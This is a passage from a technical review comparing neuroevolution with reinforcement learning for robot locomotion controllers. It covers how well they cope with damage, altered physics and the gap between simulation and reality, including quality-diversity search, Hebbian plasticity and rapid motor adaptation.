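*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues, 2022) compared eight methods on simulated robots with one faulty leg, a kind of damage that Triebold and Yaman did not test. Each method produces a collection of different controllers. A collection may help because a gait that was second best on a healthy robot, such as hopping on one leg, may be the best one left after the damage.

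Four of the methods use quality-diversity search. In the best-known version, MAP-Elites, the researcher chooses a way to describe behaviour, such as the fraction of time each foot touches the ground. The range of possible behaviours is then split into cells, 1,024 in this study, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Pick controllers at random from the filled cells, copy them and mutate the copies.
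2. Run each copy and record its score and its behaviour.
3. Put the copy in the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a controller with a lower score.

A slow hopping gait can survive this process because it competes only with other hopping gaits. A second method, AURORA, works similarly but learns its own description of behaviour. The other two methods, the hybrids PGA-MAP-Elites and PGA-AURORA, mutate some copies at random and improve others with gradients from TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

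The four gradient-based methods each train one network with an extra input that selects one of five "skills". A reward bonus encourages the skills to differ.

Chalumeau and colleagues trained all eight methods for two hours on the same model of graphics card, with five random seeds and two hidden layers of 256 units. They then changed the gravity, or the strength of the motors in one leg, and allowed no further training. They ran every controller 100 times in the new conditions and reported the one with the highest median score.

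When the change was smaller than 50 per cent, the hybrids did about as well as the gradient-based methods, and the two purely evolutionary methods did worse on all three robots. Quality-diversity search had the advantage when changes were larger, and a quality-diversity method did best in 10 of the 12 most extreme conditions. With gravity at a quarter of its normal strength, PGA-MAP-Elites lost no more than 40 per cent of its score, while the gradient-based methods lost at least 60 per cent.

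Plain MAP-Elites looks even more resilient by this measure, but it started from a much lower score. On the four-legged Ant, it lost at most 20 per cent of its score over the whole range of gravity, while most methods lost at least 70 per cent at the extremes. Its median score before the change was 425, compared with 1,710 for the best gradient-based method. The gradient-based method would have to lose 80 per cent of its score to fall to 340, the score MAP-Elites has after a 20 per cent loss.

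The methods also had very different amounts of experience, even though they trained for the same length of time. The gradient-based methods completed 8.5 to 10 million simulated steps, the hybrids 110 to 180 million, and the purely evolutionary methods 1.2 to 1.6 billion. Chalumeau and colleagues defend matching training time by arguing that only time matters when training happens in simulation. That is reasonable for an engineer choosing a method, but with such different amounts of experience, the results don't isolate the effect of the optimizer.

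The methods may also have had very different numbers of controllers to choose from, with up to 1,024 for quality-diversity search and five skills for each gradient-based method. A larger collection is more likely to contain a controller that suits the new conditions. Running 1,024 controllers 100 times each takes over 100,000 trials, which is easy in a simulator but infeasible on a damaged robot, where a controller must be chosen using far fewer trials.

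Two of the gradient-based methods perform differently even though both use the same optimizer, SAC, and the same kind of diversity bonus. One always applies the bonus, while the other, SMERL, applies it only in trials where the robot already performs close to a target score. On Ant, SMERL did clearly better when the strength of the faulty leg changed by less than 25 per cent. When it changed by more than 60 per cent, the method that always applies the bonus did as well or better. So favouring diversity seems to help with large changes under gradient training too.

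Chalumeau and colleagues also moved the target in a maze that Ant had learned to navigate. The hybrids did about as well as the two gradient-based methods that always give the diversity bonus. During training, all four gradient-based methods had found an unintended way to jump over a wall, but an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm with no such bonus had not. A search for varied behaviour can therefore find weaknesses in a simulator as well as useful alternative gaits.

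### Matched networks without a change

Brych and Cully (2020) kept more conditions the same in *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks*. They used MAP-Elites and PPO to train a simulated six-legged robot to walk as far as it could in five seconds. They ran both algorithms in the same simulator and chose their network sizes from the same set of small sizes. They gave PPO 620 billion simulated frames for tuning and training, and MAP-Elites 500 billion.

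Each algorithm then ran 20 times with its best settings. When the network received only a clock signal, the median distance was 3 metres with MAP-Elites and 1.5 metres with PPO, which often made the robot flip onto its back and walk upside down. When the network also received the robot's joint angles, the median was 6.9 metres with MAP-Elites and 6.6 metres with PPO.

However, Brych and Cully tested the controllers only in the simulator where they were trained, so the results don't show how well the controllers transfer. The simulator also had no noise, which suits MAP-Elites. If scores were noisy, a controller that once scored well by luck could keep its cell until another beat that score. Brych and Cully acknowledge that noise is a problem for the algorithm.

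### Altered video games

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, carried out a zero-shot test, though in video games rather than on robots. In CarRacing, the agent sees an image of a car on a winding track and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. Tang and colleagues took agents trained on the standard game and changed only its appearance. They shifted the colours of the road and grass, covered the sides of the screen with black bars, or added a red blob near the car. These are the average scores over 100 episodes, where 900 counts as solving the game:

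| Agent | Standard game | New colours | Black bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional network, evolved by a GA | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| Conventional network, trained with PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
| Attention agent, evolved by CMA-ES | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |

The first two rows best compare evolution with gradients. The GA agent kept 51, 79 and 97 per cent of its standard score in the three altered games, and the PPO agent kept 58, 71 and 99 per cent. Scores varied so much between episodes that none of the three differences between these agents is statistically significant. With only one trained agent each, the test could miss a modest advantage for either method, but the results show no sign that evolution by itself made the agent more robust. The networks also differed in size, with about 4.7 million weights in the GA agent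 and 446,000 in the PPO agent.

The attention agent did much better because it cuts the screen into 529 overlapping squares, ranks them by importance and passes only the positions of the top ten to a small network that steers the car. This network never receives any colours, so a change in the grass can affect it only by changing which squares rank highest. The whole agent has 3,667 weights.

Evolution contributed indirectly by making it easier to use a form of controller that transfers well, even if that form would transfer equally well after another kind of training. The controller sorts the squares and keeps only ten, a step that ordinary backpropagation can't pass through. CMA-ES can train it because it needs only the final score. Gradient methods can train similar selection steps, but they need additions such as random sampling.

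The world model's results show that the training goal matters too. The world model has the same architecture as the GA agent, but its vision network learned to reconstruct the screen image, while the GA evolved the whole agent to drive. It did better than the GA agent with new colours but much worse with the bars and the blob. Tang and colleagues suggest that a network trained to reconstruct images stores details irrelevant to driving, which mislead the controller when they change.

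Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes suited an agent built on attention, but it failed under others. When they added a false second lane beside the road, the agent crossed over and drove in it. When they replaced the grass with online videos, it stopped and attended to a cat. With random noise as the background, its average score fell to −58. An agent trained from scratch with the noise still attended to the noise instead of the road and scored only 577.

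In *On the Generalization Capability of Evolved Counterpropagation Neuro-controllers for Robot Navigation*, Moshaiov and Zadok (2020) compared two forms of controller and evolved both, which gives cleaner evidence about the effect of form. One was an ordinary feed-forward network. The other sorts sensor readings into groups of similar readings, then chooses an action for each group. They evolved both in one simulated maze and tested them in a very different one. Only the networks that grouped their readings could navigate the new maze. The study had no gradient-trained controllers, but it shows that two kinds of evolved controller can differ as much in how well they transfer as people sometimes expect evolved and gradient-trained ones to.

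### Learning a series of harder tasks

In *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?*, Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of algorithms to find out which ones can master a hard task by working up through easier versions. Training continues throughout, so their experiments test continued learning rather than zero-shot transfer. They ran each condition ten times.

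One group of tasks used logic circuits instead of robots. In the parity task, a network receives a row of bits and reports whether the number of ones is odd. It starts with two bits and gets another, up to six, only when it answers correctly for every combination. The second task is to imitate a simplified version of a processor's arithmetic unit. Each of its nine levels adds an operation, and the network must still perform all the earlier ones.

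| Method | Parity | Arithmetic unit |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | Solved every level | Solved every level |
| NEAT | Solved every level | Stopped at level 5 |
| HyperNEAT | Early progress, then a sharp decline | Early progress, then a sharp decline |
| PPO | Stopped at the first level | Stopped at the first level |

HyperNEAT uses NEAT to evolve a small network that generates the controller's weights, so one mutation can change many weights at once. This may be why HyperNEAT had trouble adding to an earlier solution without damaging it.

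PPO failed because it had trouble moving from one level to the next, not because the final task was too hard. When Nisioti and colleagues trained it on six-bit parity from the start, it solved the problem perfectly, while NEAT did slightly worse than it had when trained on the easier levels first. Reinforcement learning has long had trouble with tasks that change during training. One possible reason here is that PPO's random variation shrinks as it masters a level, so it rarely tries the new answers that the next level requires.

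The PPO and CMA-ES networks also differed in structure. Both had 24 hidden neurons, but PPO's were in six layers of four, while the CMA-ES network had every possible connection that skips over layers. The evolved networks went through every combination of bits in each trial, so their scores didn't depend on chance, whereas PPO learned from one randomly chosen combination at a time.

Tuning is a less likely explanation. Nisioti and colleagues tuned PPO on the version it solved, six-bit parity without the easier levels. But they also tuned NEAT on parity without the easier levels, and CMA-ES did best with its default settings.

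### Mazes and obstacles

The other group of tasks used simulated robots. In the maze, a ball-shaped robot had to pass seven invisible markers in order on its way to food. At each step, its reward was the number of markers it had passed, plus a fraction for its progress toward the next one.

In the maze, NEAT reached about five markers on average, CMA-ES and HyperNEAT about three, and PPO only one. Nisioti and colleagues also tried giving PPO the coordinates of the next marker, but it got no further. MAP-Elites, which keeps a varied collection of controllers, explored the whole maze and found the food, but it scored poorly because it did not collect the markers in order.

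The maze stays the same from trial to trial, so this experiment mainly tests whether an algorithm can extend a partial solution without losing it. A robot that moves to a slippery floor faces a different problem, because its existing behaviour may stop working.

NEAT's advantage in the maze also depended on the simple body. When Nisioti and colleagues replaced the ball-shaped robot with the four-legged Ant, NEAT reached only the first marker. They also tested an easy maze with a dead end that traps robots heading straight for the food. HyperNEAT got the ball around the trap and PPO did not, but HyperNEAT failed with Ant.

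In the obstacle task, HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, crossed a flat stretch and then three groups of obstacles of increasing height. NEAT scored best, though PPO did much better than it had in the maze. PPO's robot ran fast but roughly, lost points for its motor use and often flipped over.

Nisioti and colleagues then made all the obstacles the same height. At medium height, NEAT's score dropped and PPO's didn't change, which suggests that NEAT had benefited from starting with easier obstacles. At the greatest height, PPO's robot got stuck at the first obstacle. NEAT's robot got past the obstacles, but mostly by flipping over, so its higher score is weak evidence that it had learned a better way to cross them.

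Nisioti and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few reinforcement-learning methods and left out some designed for changing tasks. They also expect that PPO would have improved with separate tuning for each task, since the choice of network mattered most when they tuned PPO. For the robot tasks, they tuned it only on walking with Ant. Their results are good evidence that standard PPO can get stuck on a sequence of tasks that some evolutionary algorithms handle, but weaker evidence about gradient training in general.

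*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) also compares a GA and an ES with PPO over sequences of tasks. It measures how much random change to its weights a network can tolerate before it can no longer do the task, and includes only networks that had solved the task. Over the last five tasks, 27 per cent of the saved PPO networks had not solved their task, compared with 3 per cent of the GA's. Among the networks included, those from ES tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as those from PPO, depending on how tolerance is defined.

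This result agrees with Lehman and colleagues' humanoid experiment and extends it to simpler control and grid-world tasks. But it still shows only how robust a controller is to changes in its own parameters, not how well it performs in a changed environment.

### "Evolutionary" methods that do not evolve controllers

Some studies with "evolution" in the title compare something else. Paul and Deshmukh (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest*, retrained agents after a sudden change in their surroundings and found that an evolutionary method usually adapted faster than PPO and two other reinforcement-learning algorithms. The method has no population of controllers and no mutation. It keeps a table of the probability of each action in each state and updates it with

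new π(s, a) = π(s, a) · f(s, a) / Σ π(s, a′) f(s, a′)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, f(s, a) is the average return of the trials that took action a in state s, and the sum runs over all the actions available in that state. Suppose a state has two equally likely actions with average returns of 60 and 40. After one update their probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent, and after a second update with the same returns they are about 69 and 31 per cent.

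Biologists use the same equation to describe how successful types spread through a population. In this method, the "population" is the set of action probabilities in one state. PPO also makes rewarded actions more likely, so the method is closer to PPO than to a genetic algorithm.

The tasks were small grid worlds, such as a frozen lake with extra holes or a room with new walls and pools of lava. The comparison algorithms used neural networks, in which learning about one state also affects others, while a table can be updated one state at a time. The faster adaptation may come partly from that difference, and it is not evidence about evolved controllers.

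Other work uses evolution to design part of the gradient training. *Evolving Pareto-Optimal Actor-Critic Algorithms for Generalizability and Stability* (Garau-Luis, Miao and colleagues, 2022) introduced MetaPG, which evolves the loss function, the formula that gradient training minimizes. MetaPG starts with the formula for SAC and changes individual operations. It scores each new formula by training controllers in one setting, such as a cart balancing a one-metre pole, then testing them without further training in changed settings, such as with poles from 0.1 to 3 metres long.

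The best formulas scored up to 20 per cent higher than SAC across the varied settings, and about 10 per cent higher in a more complex simulator with changes such as different friction. Every controller learned by gradients, so the results show how much transfer can vary among gradient-trained controllers. The evolutionary search favoured formulas whose controllers did well in the varied settings, which may partly explain the improvement.

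*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar idea to the reward. An outer search evolves the reward function, PPO trains a controller with it, and the search receives only the controller's total scores in a set of altered simulators. On four simulated robot tasks, the resulting controllers did better in new environments than plain PPO and about as well as controllers trained with domain randomization. The method used more simulated steps than plain PPO, and its advantage also depends on information about varied conditions that plain PPO never received.

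None of these comparisons trained an evolution strategy and PPO on the same network in the same simulator, with a suitable reward for each, and then tested both outside the training range. The differences in outcome all come with other differences between the methods:

| Study | Change | Training afterwards? | What differed besides the optimizer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalumeau and colleagues | Gravity, strength of one leg, position of a target | No, but trials to pick the best controller | Simulated steps, probably the number of controllers to choose from | Hybrids of evolution and gradients matched gradient methods under small changes; quality-diversity search usually won under extreme ones |
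| Brych and Cully | None | Not applicable | Information about behaviour, amount of tuning | MAP-Elites walked farther than PPO |
| Tang and colleagues | Appearance of a game | No | Size and form of the network | GA and PPO agents lost similar amounts; the evolved attention agent lost little |
| Nisioti and colleagues, circuits | More bits or operations at each level | Yes | Wiring of the network, how it received the inputs | CMA-ES solved every level; PPO stopped at the first |
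| Nisioti and colleagues, maze | Next marker in a fixed maze | Yes | Network, tuning | NEAT did best with a simple body but reached only one marker with Ant |
| Nisioti and colleagues, obstacles | Higher obstacles along a fixed course | Yes | Network, tuning | NEAT scored best; PPO ran faster but often flipped over |
| Paul and Deshmukh | New obstacles in grid worlds | Yes | Table instead of a neural network | The table-based method usually adapted faster, but it did not evolve controllers |

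## Adjusting a controller after simulation

Most of the controllers described so far ran on a real robot or in an altered simulator using only what they had learned in training. A few trials in the new setting, or a network that adjusts itself as it runs, can compensate for many of the simulator's errors. Researchers have combined these methods with both evolutionary and gradient training, so the results are also evidence about whether the ability to adapt comes from the optimizer or from the form of the controller.

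### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

Jakobi used random variation to mask a simulator's errors, which requires the designer to guess where the errors are. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, object that he gave no general method for choosing what to vary or by how much, and that the choice is especially hard for legged robots. Their transferability approach leaves the simulator unchanged. It uses a few trials on the real robot to learn which behaviours the simulator predicts accurately, and evolution then avoids the others.

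One experiment used a four-legged robot with eight motors. Each motor followed a sine wave, and only two numbers set the shape of all eight waves. Fitness was the distance covered in ten seconds. The best controllers from ten runs of evolution in simulation averaged 1,294 millimetres in the simulator but only 411 on the robot, where the distances varied widely.

Mouret and colleagues could map the whole range of controllers because each had only two parameters. They ran 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one important peak. The high-scoring areas overlapped in only one small region, but it contained many controllers that covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and on the robot, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. The simulator was therefore good enough to find a useful gait, as long as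 the search stayed where the simulation was accurate. Ordinary evolution did not favour this region, because some gaits elsewhere scored just as well or better in simulation. Many of these relied on slipping feet or unstable movements, which the simulator modelled poorly.

The transferability approach gives each controller two scores, its distance in simulation and an estimate of how well the simulation matches reality for that controller. It works as follows:

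1. Run every controller in the simulator and record the distance, the average height of the body and the final heading.
2. Every 20 generations, pick the controller that differs most from the rest of the population and run it on the real robot. The difference between its real and simulated paths is its mismatch.
3. Use the mismatches measured so far to predict the mismatch of every other controller from its simulated behaviour.
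4. Select on both scores, favouring controllers that no other controller beats on both.
5. At the end, set aside the controllers whose predicted match is too poor, and take the one with the longest simulated distance from the rest.

With 200 generations, this takes about ten real trials. The prediction in step 3 is a weighted average of the measured mismatches. In the usual form of this method,

predicted mismatch = Σ (mᵢ / dᵢ²) / Σ (1 / dᵢ²)

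where mᵢ is the mismatch of tested controller i, and dᵢ is the distance between its simulated behaviour and that of the new controller. Suppose a gait with a mismatch of 8 lies at a distance of 1, and a gait with a mismatch of 1 lies at a distance of 2. The prediction is (8 + 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 6.6, so the new controller looks almost as unreliable as its nearest neighbour.

Ten trials would be far too few to learn how the robot moves, but Mouret and colleagues argue that it is much easier to predict when the simulator is wrong. For example, simulated robots often jump unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a simple limit on body height would identify those gaits.

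The transferability approach produced gaits that went significantly farther on the real robot than those from any of the alternatives, across at least ten runs of each method. The alternatives included evolving directly on the robot with 20 trials, adjusting the best simulated controller with ten steps of local search on the robot, and using the real trials to predict the robot's distance directly. The transferability approach chose gaits that covered about the same distance in simulation and reality. These were not the best possible gaits in either, because the approach rejects gaits that the simulator models inaccurately, even if they would work well on the robot.

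The task was easy in that a controller had only two parameters and many settings worked well. The comparison left out Jakobi's method, so it doesn't show whether ten real trials help more than well-chosen random variation. Mouret and colleagues report similar results from a second experiment, modelled on Jakobi's T-maze.

The approach doesn't require evolution. Mouret and colleagues note that other optimizers that can handle constraints would also work, and a gradient method could subtract the predicted mismatch from the return. An evolving population is convenient, though, because it always supplies a range of different controllers to try on the robot.

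### Correcting the simulator or the motors

Data from real trials can also improve the simulator. Evolutionary roboticists did this automatically in 2006 and 2007, and SimOpt and ASAP later did it for gradient training. ASAP trains a second network that adds a correction to each action so that the simulated robot reaches the same state as the real one.

Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, do the reverse and make the robot's motors behave like the simulated ones. In their simulator, each joint moves like a weight on a damped spring:

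I · θ″ = K(θ_goal − θ) − D · θ′ + f

Here θ is the angle of the joint, θ′ its speed and θ″ its acceleration. The policy chooses the goal angle, I is the inertia, K the stiffness of the spring, D the damping and f any outside force. Real motors also have friction, slack in the gears and delays. Yamamori and colleagues therefore put a small control program on each joint, which repeats these steps 500 times a second:

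1. Measure the angle and speed of the real joint.
2. Work out how the simulated joint would move toward the same goal, and the torque that an ideal motor would need for that movement.
3. Add a correction for any difference between the real joint and the simulated one.
4. Compare the commanded torque with the measured motion to estimate the effect of friction and other disturbances, and cancel it.

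To test this, they trained a policy with PPO to trace a figure of eight with a seven-joint arm. They then ran it on the real arm with four kinds of motor control, five times each, and measured how far the hand strayed from its simulated path:

| Motor control | Average deviation |
|---|---|
| Factory settings | 37 mm |
| Simple feedback, tuned by hand | 4.7 mm |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 2.6 mm |
| Steps 1 to 4 | 1.3 mm |

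This is good evidence that the motors caused most of the gap on this arm. It also shows that carefully tuning an ordinary controller would have removed about nine tenths of the difference. ASAP did not do much better than the factory settings, because its correction network produced such large actions that training became unstable. But Yamamori and colleagues set up ASAP themselves, on a robot very different from the humanoid it was designed for, so this result is weak evidence against ASAP in general.

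The same motor control let a humanoid with 22 joints walk forward without further training. Yamamori and colleagues report no success rate for it. They also used domain randomization in training, varying static friction between 0.3 and 1.6. The method is "zero-shot" because the policy never trains on the robot, though the control program needs a rough measurement of each motor's properties.

Correcting the motors leaves other errors in place. It would probably not have helped the four-legged robot of Mouret and colleagues much, because the gap between simulation and reality there came mostly from the contact between the robot's feet and the floor. The correction also does not depend on how the policy was trained, so an evolved controller that outputs goal angles could use the same motor control unchanged.

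### Choosing from a repertoire after damage

Correcting a robot's motors in the laboratory does not help if a leg breaks later. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) prepared a six-legged robot for such damage by giving it thousands of gaits. To produce these gaits, they introduced MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best controller found for each type of behaviour.

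The robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers described each gait. Cully and colleagues classified gaits by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, using five levels for each of the six legs, which gave 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells. Starting from 400 random controllers, MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 cells in 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer. All trials used an undamaged robot on flat ground, so the repertoire contained no gaits made for particular injuries, though it included some that hardly used a given leg.

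A damaged robot can't test its whole repertoire, as Chalumeau and colleagues did in simulation. Cully and colleagues solve this problem by letting each real trial change the predictions for similar gaits. After one trial, of gait t, the predicted speed of any other gait x is approximately

new prediction for x = simulated speed of x + k · (real speed of t − simulated speed of t)

where k measures how similar the two gaits are. It depends on the distance d between their foot-contact fractions:

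k = (1 + √5·d/ρ + 5d²/3ρ²) · exp(−√5·d/ρ), with ρ = 0.4

Suppose gait A's simulated speed is 0.40 metres per second, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.10. In gait B, the fraction of time one foot spends on the ground is 0.25 higher than in A. This gives a distance of 0.25 and a k of about 0.75, so B's predicted speed falls from 0.38 to about 0.15. In gait C, the fractions for two feet each differ from A's by 0.5. This gives a k of about 0.2, so C's prediction falls only from 0.35 to 0.29. The robot would therefore try C next, although B was faster in simulation. After more trials, a statistical model called a Gaussian process combines all the results in a similar way. It also adds a small bonus for gaits whose speed is still uncertain.

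The search stops when the best measured speed is at least 90 per cent of the highest speed predicted for any gait. Cully and colleagues also set a limit of 20 trials, which the robot reached in only 2 of 240 runs. The table gives median speeds from 40 runs in each condition, next to the speed of a standard hand-designed gait:

| Condition of the real robot | Hand-designed gait | Gait chosen from the repertoire |
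|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

With one of the four injuries, the robot typically needed 8 trials and 66 seconds to find a new gait. The undamaged robot needed 3 trials, so the method also compensates quickly for the ordinary gap between simulation and reality.

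The hand-designed gait is an easy rival, because it makes no attempt to adapt. Cully and colleagues ran a more informative comparison in simulation, where they removed one leg at a time and replaced parts of their method. Each speed is a median over 480 runs:

| Search on the damaged robot | Uses the repertoire? | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | 0.26 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
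| Random choice | Yes | 0.21 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Gaussian process without the simulated speeds | Yes | 0.20 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Policy gradient | Yes | 0.13 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Gaussian process | No | 0.04 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| Policy gradient | No | 0.02 m/s | 0.06 m/s |

Trying random gaits from the repertoire and keeping the fastest worked about five times as well as the best search without a repertoire. Most of the recovery therefore comes from having thousands of good, varied gaits, and choosing cleverly which ones to try adds less.

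The last two rows give an unfair comparison of evolution and gradients. Those searches began on the damaged robot with no prior training, while the repertoire drew on 40 million simulated trials. The policy gradient also needed 15 trials to estimate each gradient, so it had made only one update after 17 trials. PPO with comparable training in simulation would have been a much stronger baseline.

A repertoire helps only if it contains something suitable. Cully and colleagues also tested an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. They damaged its joints in 14 different ways and did 15 runs for each. The arm reached the bin in every run for 12 kinds of damage, but in only 60 and 80 per cent of runs for the other two, where the repertoire didn't contain the movements it needed.

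Gradient methods can also help fill a repertoire, as in the hybrids that Chalumeau and colleagues tested. The procedure for choosing a gait needs only each gait's description and simulated speed, so it would work equally well with a repertoire from any source.

### Networks that change their own weights

A robot that picks from a repertoire has to stop its work and experiment. Plastic networks avoid this by changing their weights continuously while they run, according to a fixed rule. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, used a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which the change in a connection depends on the activity of the two neurons it joins:

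Δw = η · (A·oᵢ·oⱼ + B·oᵢ + C·oⱼ + D)

Here w is the weight of the connection, oᵢ is the activity of the sending neuron and oⱼ is that of the receiving neuron. The other five letters are coefficients that stay fixed during a trial. Suppose η is 0.1, A is 0.2, B and C are zero, and D is −0.05. If the sending neuron has activity 1 and the receiving neuron 0.5, the weight grows by 0.1 · (0.1 − 0.05) = 0.005. If damage changes the robot's movements so that the receiving neuron's activity drops to 0.1, the weight instead shrinks by 0.003 at each step. The controller can change this way without any signal that the robot is damaged.

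Najarro and Risi gave every connection its own five learning-rule coefficients and evolved them with a version of OpenAI-ES. The weights were random at the start of each trial, so the rule had to turn a random network into a working walking controller while the trial was running. For comparison, they used the same algorithm to evolve ordinary networks with fixed weights.

They trained both kinds of network on two versions of a simulated four-legged robot, one healthy and one with a damaged right front leg. Then they damaged the left front leg instead and measured the distance travelled, averaged over 100 trials:

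| Body | In training? | Fixed weights | Hebbian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Yes | 1,604 | 1,051 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,431 | 1,019 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 68 | 452 |

The fixed-weight network walked farther on the familiar bodies but hardly moved with the new injury. Both kinds of network had the same optimizer and training bodies, so this is evidence that the form of the controller caused the difference. However, the table shows the best performers from a single run of evolution. Performance with the new injury varied a lot between Hebbian runs, although no fixed-weight run produced a network that could walk with that injury.

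Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, repeated the comparison with a different implementation and added a third kind of network, an LSTM, whose weights stay fixed but whose internal memory changes as it runs. They used an evolution strategy to train all three networks on four bodies: a healthy one, one with a damaged left front leg, one with a damaged right front leg, and one with longer back legs. They then tested the networks on a body with front legs 50 per cent longer than normal.

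| Network | Average distance on the four training bodies | Distance with longer front legs | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 1,368 | 202 | 15% |
| LSTM | 1,129 | 314 | 28% |
| Hebbian | 938 | 364 | 39% |

The networks rank in the same order as before, but the advantage is much smaller. Distances on the new body varied so much that the ranking of the LSTM and the Hebbian network is uncertain. In a car-racing game where Palm and colleagues changed the road's friction or pushed the car to one side, all three networks coped with the variation left out of training. A fixed network may be enough when the behaviour it learned in training still roughly works.

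These results also complicate the overfitting explanation from the work on robot swarms. A Hebbian network has five evolved coefficients for every weight in the fixed network (61,440 instead of 12,288 in Najarro and Risi's walking task), so by that explanation it should have overfitted more. Palm and colleagues still suspected that so many separate rules limited generalization, and tried having connections share a smaller number. With the resulting networks, the robot barely moved, even when undamaged. They attribute this to the difficulty of evolving the rules and their assignment to connections together, and report that other researchers improved generalization by gradually merging similar rules.

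The most recent comparison of evolved Hebbian networks with PPO is *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano, 2026). It trained both on three bodies of the four-legged Ant, one healthy and two with one front leg shortened, then tested them on two new bodies with one back leg shortened. PPO did significantly better on the training bodies, but the Hebbian networks did better on both new ones.

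The Hebbian networks' advantage over PPO may not come from evolution, because the optimizer wasn't the only difference between them. PPO trained a network with fixed weights and no memory for 1 billion steps with default settings, while the Hebbian networks trained for 6 billion steps. The test also didn't include a fixed-weight network trained with an evolution strategy. In the experiments of Najarro and Risi and of Palm and colleagues, such networks scored well on familiar bodies and poorly on a new one, as PPO did here. PPO's weakness is therefore more likely due to its network's lack of plasticity than to gradient training.

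Hebbian networks may not learn about the new body in any ordinary sense. Dittrich and colleagues found that in a simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, the network's weights rose and fell in time with the robot's steps. When they stopped the weight updates, the robot could no longer run, so the changing weights were part of what produced the gait. By contrast, Najarro and Risi had earlier found that their four-legged robot needed only 30 to 80 updates to reach good weights, which then worked when frozen.

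Dittrich and colleagues got the runner's weights to settle by updating them less often and averaging each neuron's activity over several steps. Freezing the settled weights made little difference. When the runner hit a hanging 50-kilogram pendulum, the weights changed briefly and then returned almost to their earlier values. But for runners with damaged legs, even networks updated this way evolved oscillating weights. Dittrich and colleagues suggest that the oscillations may help a network switch between different ways of walking.

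Training also remains unreliable. In simulations of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, 13 of 60 evolutionary runs failed to produce stable walking. None of these studies tested a Hebbian network on a real robot.

### Policies that infer the robot's properties

Gradient-trained robots more often adapt by estimating what has changed. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation, which combines a base policy with an adaptation module. The base policy controls the legs and takes a compact description of the current conditions, such as friction and load, as an extra input. The simulator can supply this description in training, but a real robot cannot measure it directly. The adaptation module therefore learns to estimate it from the robot's recent movements and commands. For example, if the legs move less than usual in response to a command, the robot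 may be carrying a heavy load.

Adjusting a controller after simulation can avoid some of the caution that domain randomization causes. In the earlier example, where the floor's grip limit varied evenly between 0.8 and 1.2, a robot that couldn't sense the limit did best at a speed of 0.8. A robot that could infer the limit perfectly would run at 0.8 on the worst floor and 1.2 on the best, averaging 1. Real robots benefit less because they need time to estimate the limit and may slip in the meantime.

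Kumar and colleagues trained their controller entirely in simulation, on varied terrain, and ran it on a Unitree A1 without further training. The controller handled rocks, sand, long grass, stairs and slippery ground. This is stronger evidence of real-world adaptation than any of the Hebbian experiments provide, although a fair comparison would require giving other controllers the same varied training.

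Such an estimate depends on what the simulator varied. If a leg breaks and no simulated robot had a broken leg, the description has no entry for it, and the module may instead estimate a heavy load or a slippery floor. The resulting adjustment could help by luck or make matters worse.

### Optimizer or form?

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that changed the controller but kept the same optimizer. In controllers trained with evolution strategies, plasticity helped with a new injury, and both plasticity and memory helped with longer front legs. Memory also helped controllers trained with gradients, on the real arm used by Peng and colleagues and on OpenAI's robot hand. These gains are large compared with any advantage that direct comparisons of evolution and gradient training have so far shown for either method alone.

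Neither form of controller is tied to one family of optimizers. Palm and colleagues trained an LSTM with an evolution strategy, and Dittrich and colleagues point out that backpropagation can train simple Hebbian rules. Evolution strategies allow more freedom in designing the rule because they need only the total score of each trial. No one has yet trained the same adaptive network with both optimizers and then damaged the robot in a new way, so the optimizer could still make a smaller contribution.

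A controller needs suitable training as well as a suitable architecture. If friction never changes in the simulator, a network gains nothing by estimating it, so neither ES nor PPO will favour one that does. Najarro and Risi likewise expect that Hebbian networks would need training on many kinds of random damage to generalize reliably.

The methods also use different information on the robot, which limits what each can correct. Hebbian networks and Rapid Motor Adaptation respond to the robot's movements but receive no score while they run, so if their adjustment produces a slow, limping gait, they have no signal for switching to another. The six-legged robot of Cully and colleagues measured its own speed, so it could reject a gait that had performed well in simulation, though this took about a minute of failed attempts.
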